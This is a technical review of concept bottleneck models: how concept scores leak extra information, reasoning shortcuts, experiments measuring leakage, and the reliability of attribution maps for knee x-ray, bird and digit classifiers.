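*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a distinction from statistics to explain why ordinary training allows a concept score to carry other information. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it retains nothing else. The concept loss trains g to make each concept recoverable from its own unit, which pushes towards sufficiency, but no term in the usual objective pushes towards minimality. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as the concept could be read from it.

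The black-wing score of 0.90 or 0.99, for example, is sufficient because both values mean "yes", but it isn't minimal because the value also shows which species it is.

A Minimal CBM adds the missing pressure. For each unit's output z_j, it tries to reduce I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information about the image that remains in the unit after accounting for the concept. Computing this directly is impractical, so the researchers use an upper bound. They add a component that predicts z_j from the concept label alone, and they penalise the gap between that prediction and the z_j that the image produces. With the normal distributions they choose, the penalty reduces to a squared distance, and the full training loss is

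L_Y + β Σ L_C + γ Σ (z_j − t_j)²

For a yes-or-no concept, the target t_j is +3 when the label is "yes" and −3 when it is "no". The weight γ sets the strength of the new penalty.

In the two-species example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to logits of about 2.2 and 4.6. Their squared distances from +3 are about 0.6 and 2.6. The penalty pulls both towards 3, where each bird would have a probability of about 0.95 and the score would no longer separate the species. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to z_j, so f can't easily use the small differences that remain.

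This protection lowers accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. One test used MPI3D, a set of images with known factors such as colour and size. The task was to predict an object's shape using concepts that reveal little about it. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was correct 99.9% of the time and one with the strongest penalty 24.9%, although both predicted every concept correctly. Autoregressive and stochastic models, which pass on only yes-or-no values, reached 24.2%, so roughly a quarter is probably the highest accuracy the named concepts can support.

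Accuracy fell less on CUB, where the researchers used only some of the attribute groups as concepts. The strongest penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. The weakest penalty slightly raised species accuracy, to 78.3%.

The researchers argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because it came from information outside the concepts. That is fair if the purpose is an honest explanation. A hospital that needs the better predictions may disagree. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage is benign when the concepts are incomplete.

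The argument about sufficiency shows that ordinary training permits extra information, but how much a particular model contains has to be measured. The penalty does not guarantee a score free of extra information, because it reaches zero only if the image determines the label and training succeeds completely. The paper reports that removing all the extra information remains difficult on varied images.

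Even a minimal score could lack grounding. If the clinic's marker matches the narrowing label on every training film, a predictor that uses only the marker and outputs only +3 or −3 is both sufficient and minimal on those films.

### Why answers alone can't fix what a concept means

Everything so far compares scores with true concept labels. Researchers train some models with few or no such labels, hoping that the models will learn the right concepts from the task alone. A small logical example shows why they may not.

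Let y = c₁ XOR c₂, where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Now negate both concepts:

| c₁ | c₂ | y | not c₁ | not c₂ | XOR of the negated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that outputs "absent" whenever a concept is present, and "present" whenever it is absent, still gets a perfect score on the task. So does a model that swaps the two concepts. More data of the same kind can't rule out either model, because the table already covers every case.

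The number of such solutions grows quickly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) considers XOR with three inputs. If one network processes all three together, it can map each of the eight true combinations to any of the four combinations with the same XOR. That gives 4⁸, or 65,536, error-free solutions, only one of which is intended.

The ambiguity disappears if the model applies the same detector to each input separately. Three zeros must give 0, so the detector must output 0 for a zero. Two zeros and a one must give 1, so it must output 1 for a one. Sharing a detector doesn't remove the ambiguity in the two-input version, because a shared detector that negates every input still gets all four rows right.

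Researchers call these solutions reasoning shortcuts and have studied them mostly in neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network detects concepts and a logical rule turns them into an answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops at all the right times. But if engineers reuse its detectors in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

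If two different combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, training only on answers can't single out the correct concept predictor, even with unlimited data and the correct rule built in. This result assumes that the true concepts determine the answer and that the network can learn any mapping from images to concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable inputs of XOR.

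Gaps in the training data add more shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which counts a narrower class of solutions, finds 24 of them for three-input XOR when the data include every combination of inputs and 192 when the data include only one.

The number of available shortcuts doesn't predict which solution a model will learn. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still learn the intended concepts, but they cite many cases in which models did not.

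### When concepts can be identified

In a concept bottleneck model, f is usually learned as well, which makes more errors possible. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns the rule too.

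They also prove a positive result, counting learned concepts as correct if they match the true ones up to reordering and relabelling, provided that f compensates. The doubly negated XOR model meets this standard because someone could rename its outputs after comparing them with labelled examples. It would still mislead a user if the designer had fixed the names in advance.

Their theorem says that every model that fits the answers optimally has correct concepts in this sense, under four conditions:

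- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- f is never more confident when g hedges between two concept combinations with different answers than when g commits to one of them.
- No shortcut exists among the models that map each combination of true concepts to a single combination of predicted ones, and each of those to a single answer.

The last condition depends on the task. Adding two digits satisfies it, because a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros, which identifies the zero. A sum of 1 then identifies the one, and so on. Predicting only whether the sum is odd does not satisfy it, since a model can succeed by sorting digits only into odd and even.

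Experiments matched the theory. The researchers trained a concept bottleneck model without concept labels and scored the digits it predicted by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The model's F1 was 0.99 when the task was to give the sum and 0.09 when it was to say whether the sum was odd. A different model with the correct odd-or-even rule built in reached only 0.43.

Koh and colleagues train their models on concept labels, which removes most of this freedom. Bortolotti and colleagues note that full concept supervision provably rules out wrong concepts but doesn't guarantee a correct f. They trained a model with full concept labels on pairs of digits that never included an even digit followed by an odd one. Its F1 score for the answers was 0.97 on the kinds of pairs it had seen in training and 0.40 on the kind it hadn't.

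The guarantee for the concepts is also limited, because it assumes that g matches the true concepts on every kind of input, which a finite training set can't ensure. Concept labels resolve the XOR problem, but they can't separate narrowing from a marker that always appears with it in the training films.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, use another approach that needs few concept labels. A separate method first recovers the underlying variables that generated the images, without naming them. The next step uses a small labelled set to match these variables to concepts. They prove that one version of this matching step succeeds with high probability given enough labels, and their error bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels.

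The proof assumes that the first step has worked perfectly, except that the variables may be reordered and each one rescaled or otherwise transformed. This assumption is much of what one would want to establish about a trained network. The proof also limits how strongly the recovered variables may correlate. In the simplest version, every pairwise correlation must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. The researchers report good results in tests that break the first assumption, so the conditions are probably stricter than necessary. But attributes such as "yellow crown" and "yellow primary colour" have correlations far above 1/14, so the theorem offers no assurance for data like the bird photographs.

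## Controlled experiments on information hidden in concept scores

Estimates of leakage in bits depend on how well the estimating classifiers learn. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving a model concepts that are too few or too irrelevant to support good answers. If the model still answers well, its concept scores must carry information besides the concepts.

### One knee concept at a time

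Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, did this with the knee x-rays. They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck, repeating the experiment for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they gave a predictor the true value of the same concept, as the radiologists recorded it.

| What predicts the grade (0 to 3) | RMSE with one concept | RMSE with all ten |
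|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The bottom row shows roughly how much one concept can reveal about the grade. Suppose three knees have the label "no sclerosis" and their grades are 0, 1 and 2. A predictor that uses only the label must predict the same grade for all three. The best prediction is 1, which gives an RMSE of 0.82. A model with a lower error must predict different grades for these knees, so its concept scores for them must differ even though their labels are identical.

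For each of the ten concepts, the joint model's error was lower than the error from using the concept's true value. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.80 with the true concept and 0.44 with the joint model, which was nearly as low as the joint model's error with all ten concepts.

Independent training doesn't produce this gap, because g never learns from the grade and f never learns from g's scores. In sequential training, f does learn from the scores, but g's training still doesn't reward encoding the grade.

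The separation is imperfect. For one concept, the independent model's error was 0.65, lower than the true concept's 0.70, probably because g's continuous score can show that a knee is borderline, while the radiologist had to pick a category.

The researchers had to remove concepts because, as the right-hand column shows, the true values of all ten predict the grade so well that a leaky model can't predict it noticeably better.

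### Fours and fives that never appear

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training was the main cause of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that scores can leak information even when g has never learned from the answers. Their task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the training and test images. The correct label for both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, which is no help with the task. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, guessing would be right 50% of the time, but a sequentially trained model was right 69% of the time.

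This happens because a network's score for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary it has learned for fours. A seven and an eight might get probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004. Both probabilities indicate that the image is not a four, but f can learn to use the difference between them. In the experiment, the "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images. That direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

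*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports a version of this test in which accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. Rounding turned every score into "no", so f received the same input for every image and could do no better than chance.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues withheld a concept that the task needed. Their synthetic data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" when at least two of them were present. The model had only two of the concepts. These settle the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the missing concept, so the highest possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. A predictor given their true values reached this limit, while jointly trained models exceeded 90% unless the weight on the concept loss was high.

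The researchers also found that the scores for the two named concepts carried information about the missing third concept. They measured how well each score ranked examples with the third concept above examples without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and both scores reached about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabeled unit didn't reliably isolate the missing concept. The unit sometimes carried information about the two named concepts instead.

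One variant used concepts with no meaning. Each concept was defined by whether a randomly weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random threshold. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

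A network that used the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. With enough random concepts, a soft bottleneck passes on most of the information that network used. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a related theoretical result: if a linear rule can separate the classes using d image features, random concepts will probably keep the classes separable once the number of concepts is on the order of d.

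Even yes-or-no answers to meaningless questions raised accuracy to 78.3% (middle column), so good accuracy from hard concepts doesn't prove that the concepts make sense for the task.

The amount of leakage can also depend on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. On another synthetic dataset, the true concepts predicted the answer correctly 74.5% of the time. A sequential model reached 95.9% accuracy when its concept scores were unbounded and 89.5% when a standard function limited them to between 0 and 1.

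### Finding the leak with decision trees

High accuracy from poor concepts reveals a leak somewhere in the model, but a user would also like to know which answers depend on it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo look for them with decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions until each input reaches an endpoint, or leaf. Their procedure for a sequential model is:

1. Train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. Each leaf then contains examples that the tree could not usefully divide any further.
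2. At each leaf, take the concepts that the tree used on the way there and replace their yes-or-no values with g's probabilities.
3. Try to grow the tree from that leaf, keeping the same minimum number of examples per leaf.

All the examples in a leaf have the same true values for the concepts on the path, so a new split on one of those concepts can only come from differences in g's probabilities. The fall in entropy from that split estimates the leakage in bits, and the split's position in the tree shows which group of inputs the leakage affects.

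In one case, the hard tree could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by testing whether g's probability for "solid breast pattern" was above 70%, which it tended to be for the red-headed species. A user can read that rule and decide whether to accept it, but the tree doesn't show why g's probability was higher for that species. The cause might be the breast or the bright red head.

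The method also shows more leakage with joint training than with sequential training. For images of the digits 6, 8 and 9, with concepts for length, thickness and width, the hard tree had 15 leaves. Scores from a sequential model extended three of these leaves, and scores from a joint model extended six. The largest gain from the sequential model's scores was on a leaf where accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, with 0.230 bits of leakage. On the same leaf, the joint model's scores raised accuracy to 80.7%, with 0.968 bits of leakage.

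Confining leakage to a few branches gives up much of the accuracy it can add. With 45 of the bird concepts, the hard tree identified 46.5% of species correctly and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree that could use soft scores from the first question onward reached 55.6%. A leaf that the method does not extend may still have leakage, because information spread across several scores might not make any single split worthwhile.

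### Shuffled labels and true concepts

Shuffling can make the concepts of any dataset irrelevant, not just those of a special case like digits without fours and fives. The shuffled-label test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* gives each training image the concept labels of another image, chosen at random. Labels that usually occur together still do, but they no longer describe the image. The models then train on these shuffled labels and the correct answers.

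On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the hard, latent class and stochastic models all stayed within a few points of chance. A label-free model, which gets its concept labels from an image-and-text network instead of people, scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when it had the real labels. Its accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging whether its concepts are right. Its continuous scores probably preserve information about the classes, as the random concepts did for digits.

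This result is somewhat limited because the researcher had to switch off a filter to run the test. The label-free method normally uses this filter to discard concepts it has failed to learn, and it would have removed every shuffled concept.

A companion test leaves training unchanged and compares the model's accuracy using its own concept predictions with its accuracy after they are all replaced with the true values. If f relies on what the concepts mean, the true values should work at least as well. They did for the latent class, hard and stochastic models, but the label-free model became much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, replacing just 50 of its 143 concepts lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

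That drop is harder to interpret than the shuffling result. The "true" values for these datasets also come from an image-and-text network, which can be wrong about a particular photograph. Since a label-free model has no yes-or-no scores, the test replaces each score with the average score of training images that have the same label. Some of the drop may come from that substitution.

### Swapping the classifier

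When g and f train together, g's scores can encode information in a way that only that f can use. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for this by training five models from different random starting points and connecting the g of one to the f of another. If the concept has the same meaning in both models, the swap should reduce accuracy only slightly.

The study used the CUB bird dataset and a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, which has ten concepts and five classes. All the models below were trained jointly, with λ as the weight on the concept loss.

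| Data | λ | Accuracy with own f | Accuracy with another model's f | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| Shapes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Shapes | 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Shapes | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, the models classified shapes almost perfectly, but a swapped model did no better than guessing among five classes. This is clear evidence of private codes. The swap may not have been needed to find them, though, because concept accuracy had already fallen to about the level of a coin toss. The test would be more valuable for a model that has accurate concepts but fails when swapped, and the study doesn't report one.

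The study also tried training one g with five different classifiers, each of which received a random subset of the concept scores. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%. Raising λ to 1 instead brought it to 100%, so for these shapes, giving the concept labels more weight worked better than adding classifiers.

For the birds, a swap lowered accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on average, but individual scores could still be unstable. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five concept predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

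The small average loss rules out codes that differ between models, but all five could have learned the same shortcut. If every g first recognises the species and then outputs that species' usual concepts, any f will work with any g. The bird models in this study also had a concept weight of 1, with no tests of lower weights such as the 0.01 used by Koh and colleagues.

### What hard concepts cost

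Hard concepts eliminate the parity effect, but how much accuracy a model loses with them depends on how much came from the leak. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on PartImageNet, where 40 concepts naming object parts have to distinguish 158 classes. Soft models were right 71–75% of the time and hard models 9–10%. A predictor given the true yes-or-no concepts was right only about 12% of the time. Most of the soft models' accuracy therefore came from something other than the presence or absence of the named parts, although their concept accuracy was 98–99%.

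One way a designer can respond to such a result is to conclude that 40 parts are too few and look for better concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend treating the gap between hard and soft accuracy as a warning that the concept set needs work.

The other approach is to keep the leak and control it. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabeled units, adding a penalty for wrong answers when the named concepts have their true values. It identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random starts. When the hybrid model was trained without the penalty, the average overlap was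 2.01.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts in a familiar way, but it doesn't show that those concepts account for most of the answer. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and that would not be visible in a list of the top five.

Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that hard models have difficulty recovering from concept errors, because f receives the same input for a confident "yes" as for a doubtful one. Lockhart and colleagues tried to preserve this uncertainty while preventing leakage. They ran g many times, each time with a random set of its units switched off, rounded each result to yes or no, and averaged the rounded results. On synthetic data where uncertainty about the concept was the only clue to the answer, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to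 95.2%. In the parity test, accuracy stayed at chance.

Whether the averaged votes are free of leakage depends on the definition. In the first of these tests, they helped f predict the answer better than the true concept could, which counts as leakage under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition. Lockhart and colleagues regard this improvement as legitimate because a vote of 50% expresses doubt about the concept. The results come from small, simple datasets, so they don't show how well the method would work on x-rays or bird images.

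On the CUB birds, hard concepts don't seem to reduce accuracy. Alshami and colleagues report species accuracy of 72–73% for hard models, 70–74% for soft ones and 73% for an ordinary network. This is largely because the class-level labels identify the species almost perfectly. In the swapping study, classifiers that received these labels were 98–100% accurate. If a hard g outputs a species' list of concepts, rounding leaves that list intact. The true-concept test wouldn't detect this either, because the true labels identify the species in the same way.

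## Attribution maps of the concept predictor

An attribution map shows how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output, according to a chosen method. Researchers usually make such maps for the final answer, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out that the output can be any differentiable number in the network. A concept score is such a number. For the invented knee model, one would apply the method to g's narrowing unit and ignore f and the other concepts. The map should then show which pixels produced the narrowing score of 0.90.

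### Dividing a score among the pixels

The simplest map is the gradient, which shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It can fail when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example s(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output even though it is the only input.

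Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, often an all-black one, that represents the absence of evidence. It turns the baseline into the real image in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. For pixel i and a concept score s, the contribution is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

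Suppose the narrowing score depends on just two inputs, a patch of the joint (x₁) and the clinic's marker (x₂):

s = 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₁x₂

Both inputs are 1 on this film, which gives the score of 0.90, and both are 0 in the baseline. Halfway along the path, both are 0.5. The gradient with respect to the joint is 0.5 + 0.4x₂, which averages 0.70 over the path, and the gradient with respect to the marker is 0.4x₁, which averages 0.20. The joint therefore gets an attribution of 0.70 and the marker gets 0.20.

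These shares depend on the baseline, even though the network stays the same. If the baseline image already contains the marker, x₂ is 1 throughout, so the marker gets 0 and the joint gets the full 0.90. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the real image gets no credit. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background, which such a map would never highlight. This is a problem for images of knees, where the joint space is the dark gap between the bones.

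Even with the same baseline, reasonable rules can divide the credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller input at every point on the path. Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Kůr and colleagues prove that common rules agree for weighted sums, but g is a deep network. Several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

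Gradients can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, which can make attribution maps noisy. To reduce this noise, SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image, makes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where each channel k is a coarse grid of activations A_k. It computes the average gradient α_k of the score over each grid and combines the grids:

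map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 × 14, which can pick out a region but not a fine edge. They also proposed a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM. It multiplies the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass.

### Maps of wings and legs

Margeloiu and colleagues, who ran the one-concept knee experiment, also made maps for jointly and independently trained bird models. They used Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The CUB labels split "wing pattern" into yes-or-no concepts such as solid, spotted and striped, so the team made a map for each concept and averaged the maps.

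Under both kinds of training, the "wing pattern" map covered the whole bird. The "leg color" maps missed the leg with all three methods. The researchers chose training images on which both models had predicted the concepts correctly, so the maps don't show mistaken predictions.

Independent training didn't help. It reduces leakage, but g still learns from class-level labels, which it can match by recognising the species. Reducing leakage therefore doesn't necessarily improve grounding.

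Margeloiu and colleagues supported these claims with example images. They did not score the maps over the whole dataset, so the examples show that the problem occurs but not how often.

Furby and colleagues added a measurement in their 2023 study, which attributed the answer to the concepts and the concepts to the pixels. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with an output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. They trained one independent, one sequential and two joint models to classify birds, using class-level labels. One of the joint models limited its concept scores to between 0 and 1. The four models predicted concepts with 95–97% accuracy.

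The step from answer to concepts looked sensible for the independent model and the joint model with limited scores. In their examples, only concepts that the model had predicted as present received positive credit, such as the white upperparts of the Baltimore oriole. In the other two models, absent concepts often received positive credit and present ones negative credit, which the researchers could not explain.

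The maps from concepts to pixels looked poor for all four models. They generally highlighted the entire bird, and the eye was the feature that stood out most often. For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the concepts "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had very similar maps and probabilities (0.9973 and 0.9980). The researchers inferred that the model probably used the same features to predict both.

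To measure the mismatch, they computed the distance from the most relevant pixel in each map to the point that the dataset marks for the corresponding body part. With LRP, this distance averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. A pixel picked at random would be about 114 pixels from the centre of such an image on average, and further from any other fixed point, so the most relevant pixels were not much better than random guesses. However, this measure uses only one pixel per map, which can be far from the right part even if most of the credit lies near it.

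Plain gradients and LRP gave similar distances, while Integrated Gradients gave distances about a third larger. All three were applied to the same model, so the difference came from the methods.

### Playing cards and chest x-rays

If class-level labels cause the problem, better labels should fix it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this in a follow-up paper, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, with synthetic images of three playing cards on a random background. The concepts were individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the answer was the hand's rank in three-card poker.

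The dataset had three versions with 10,000 images each. The first contained randomly dealt hands. The second balanced the types of hand, which made some cards appear together more often. The third used class-level labels, with only 11 different cards and the same three cards for every hand of a given rank. In all three, every card listed in the labels was visible.

The researchers then used LRP to compute what share of the positive credit on the three cards fell on the correct one. If credit were spread evenly, the share would be about 33%.

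| Training data | Concept accuracy | Positive credit on the correct card |
|---|---|---|
| Random or balanced hands | 99.9% | 70–80% for most concepts |
| Class-level hands | 99.99% | Low for most concepts |
| Balanced hands, no concept labels | 50.3% | 30–40% |

The first two rows have almost the same concept accuracy but very different maps. In the class-level version, the two and four of hearts always appear together, so g can predict both concepts perfectly from either card, and training does not penalize it for using the wrong one. The four of clubs appears with different cards, and its map highlights the correct card.

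A high share can still be misleading. The five of clubs had a high share in the class-level version, but the maps for other concepts, such as the ten of hearts, highlighted that card too. The measure also leaves out any attribution that falls on the background.

The results were weaker on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest x-rays. Furby and colleagues used 13 findings, such as "fracture", as concepts and compared the maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. When each x-ray had its own labels, the maps for different concepts at least looked different. When the researchers imitated class-level labels by keeping only x-rays that shared one combination of findings, the maps for all the concepts looked alike.

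But the average share of credit inside the outlines stayed below 40% even for the best concept, and for "lung opacity" the class-level model scored higher than the other model. Software had extracted the training labels from written reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. Concept accuracy was only about 75%. The card results show that a concept bottleneck model can learn to use the right part of an image when the labels are accurate and the concepts vary independently. The x-ray results suggest that separate labels for each image don't guarantee this in practice.

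### Are the maps at fault?

A map that misses the leg could mean that g ignores the leg, or that the method is bad at finding what g uses. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves say that existing methods may be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks. Sundararajan and colleagues found the two explanations so hard to separate by experiment that they turned to axioms.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that catch some bad attribution methods. In the first, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

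Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The positive and negative signs in its maps were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the picture's pixel values.

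These results weaken some of the evidence above. An Integrated Gradients map that covers the whole bird is roughly what a network with random weights might produce. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps from the same study are better evidence, since both methods responded to the network's training in these tests. The main chest x-ray maps used Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the tests. Those maps differed between the two kinds of labels, so they must have reflected the training to some extent, but it would be unwise to rely much on a figure like 40%.

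*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of sanity checks depend on the data. It describes images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network is trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the experimenter knows which object should matter to each. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed this version of the test. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore still be useful on others. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and the map may still be inaccurate.

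The playing cards serve a similar purpose for LRP. LRP found the correct card when the labels allowed g to learn it, but missed it for most concepts when they didn't. Since the type of network and the method were the same, the difference must come largely from what g had learned. I think this is the best available reply to the objection, although cards are large, separate objects, unlike a bird's leg, which is thin and attached to the rest of the body.

 

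Agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because two methods can agree by sharing a flaw. Methods often use the same calculations. For example, SmoothGrad averages gradients, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one form of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input in certain simple networks. If two methods both mostly trace edges, both will outline the bird whatever g has learned. Agreement does make it less likely that a result is a quirk of one formula, especially when the methods work differently and each has passed a test with a known answer.

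Attribution methods often disagree. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study in which three popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, frequently contradicted one another on four real datasets. For one plain bird model, Alshami and colleagues found that 0.28 of the credit fell inside the annotated region with Grad-CAM and 0.65 with Guided Grad-CAM. Two methods can disagree without either being in error, as the min(x₁, x₂) example shows, but because they can disagree, a single map can't establish which parts of an image a model uses.

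Agreement with people is also a poor test of whether a map is faithful to the model. If g relies on the clinic's marker, an accurate map should miss the radiologist's outline, even though a map that matched it would look convincing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) stresses that visual inspection can't establish faithfulness. Tests that alter the highlighted pixels are more direct, though their results depend on choices such as what replaces those pixels.

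### From maps to sketches

Even an accurate map can be hard to read, because a coloured blob over a mouth doesn't show what about the mouth mattered. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, try to solve this by turning maps into drawings. For a photograph of a face, their system works as follows:

1. A concept bottleneck model scores facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and predicts one of six expressions from them.
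2. Grad-CAM makes a map for each movement. Training penalises maps that highlight pixels far from where the movement occurs.
3. The system adds the maps together, weighting each by its concept's importance to the predicted expression.
4. A separate network turns the photograph into a line drawing, and the combined map fades out the less relevant lines.
5. The system places curved strokes along the remaining lines and adjusts them over 1,000 rounds, so that the sketch stays smooth and resembles both the photograph and the predicted expression, as judged by an image-and-text network.

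The model identified 82.0% of expressions correctly. To test the sketches, the researchers showed pictures for 33 to 167 milliseconds to 176 people who had passed a screening test. At 33 milliseconds, people named the model's predicted expression more often from a sketch than from the original photograph. At longer durations, they recalled more of the relevant facial movements from the sketches than from any alternative except the photograph. They did worst with Grad-CAM maps shown without the photograph.

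In interviews, 19 people discussed the face sketches and 10 people without clinical training discussed sketches laid over photographs of skin lesions. Some said the strokes drew their attention to wrinkles or irregular borders they had overlooked. Others found the extra lines distracting or slow to interpret.

These results show that sketches communicate quickly, but not that they explain the model accurately. Participants named the expression a picture conveyed, and the study didn't test whether they could spot the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues call the sketch a rationalization and say it uses pathways outside the original model. The system also pulls the sketch towards the predicted expression, so a face that the model wrongly classifies as angry could look angrier in the sketch than it is.

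### What happens at the highlighted spot

Making the map part of the model can avoid doubts about whether the two match. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) computes a spatial map for each concept and averages it to get the value that the classifier uses. Training pushes each map towards regions that people have marked, but the trained model needs only the image. On six datasets, the model beat the best of twelve other concept bottleneck models by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points on a measure of how well concepts match their regions.

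The map is then part of the calculation, but a deep network still produces the value at each point on it. If the map for narrowing is bright at the edge of the joint, the network might be measuring the gap between the bones or responding to a spur beside it. The gap and the spur are in the same place, so even a perfectly placed map can't rule out leakage.

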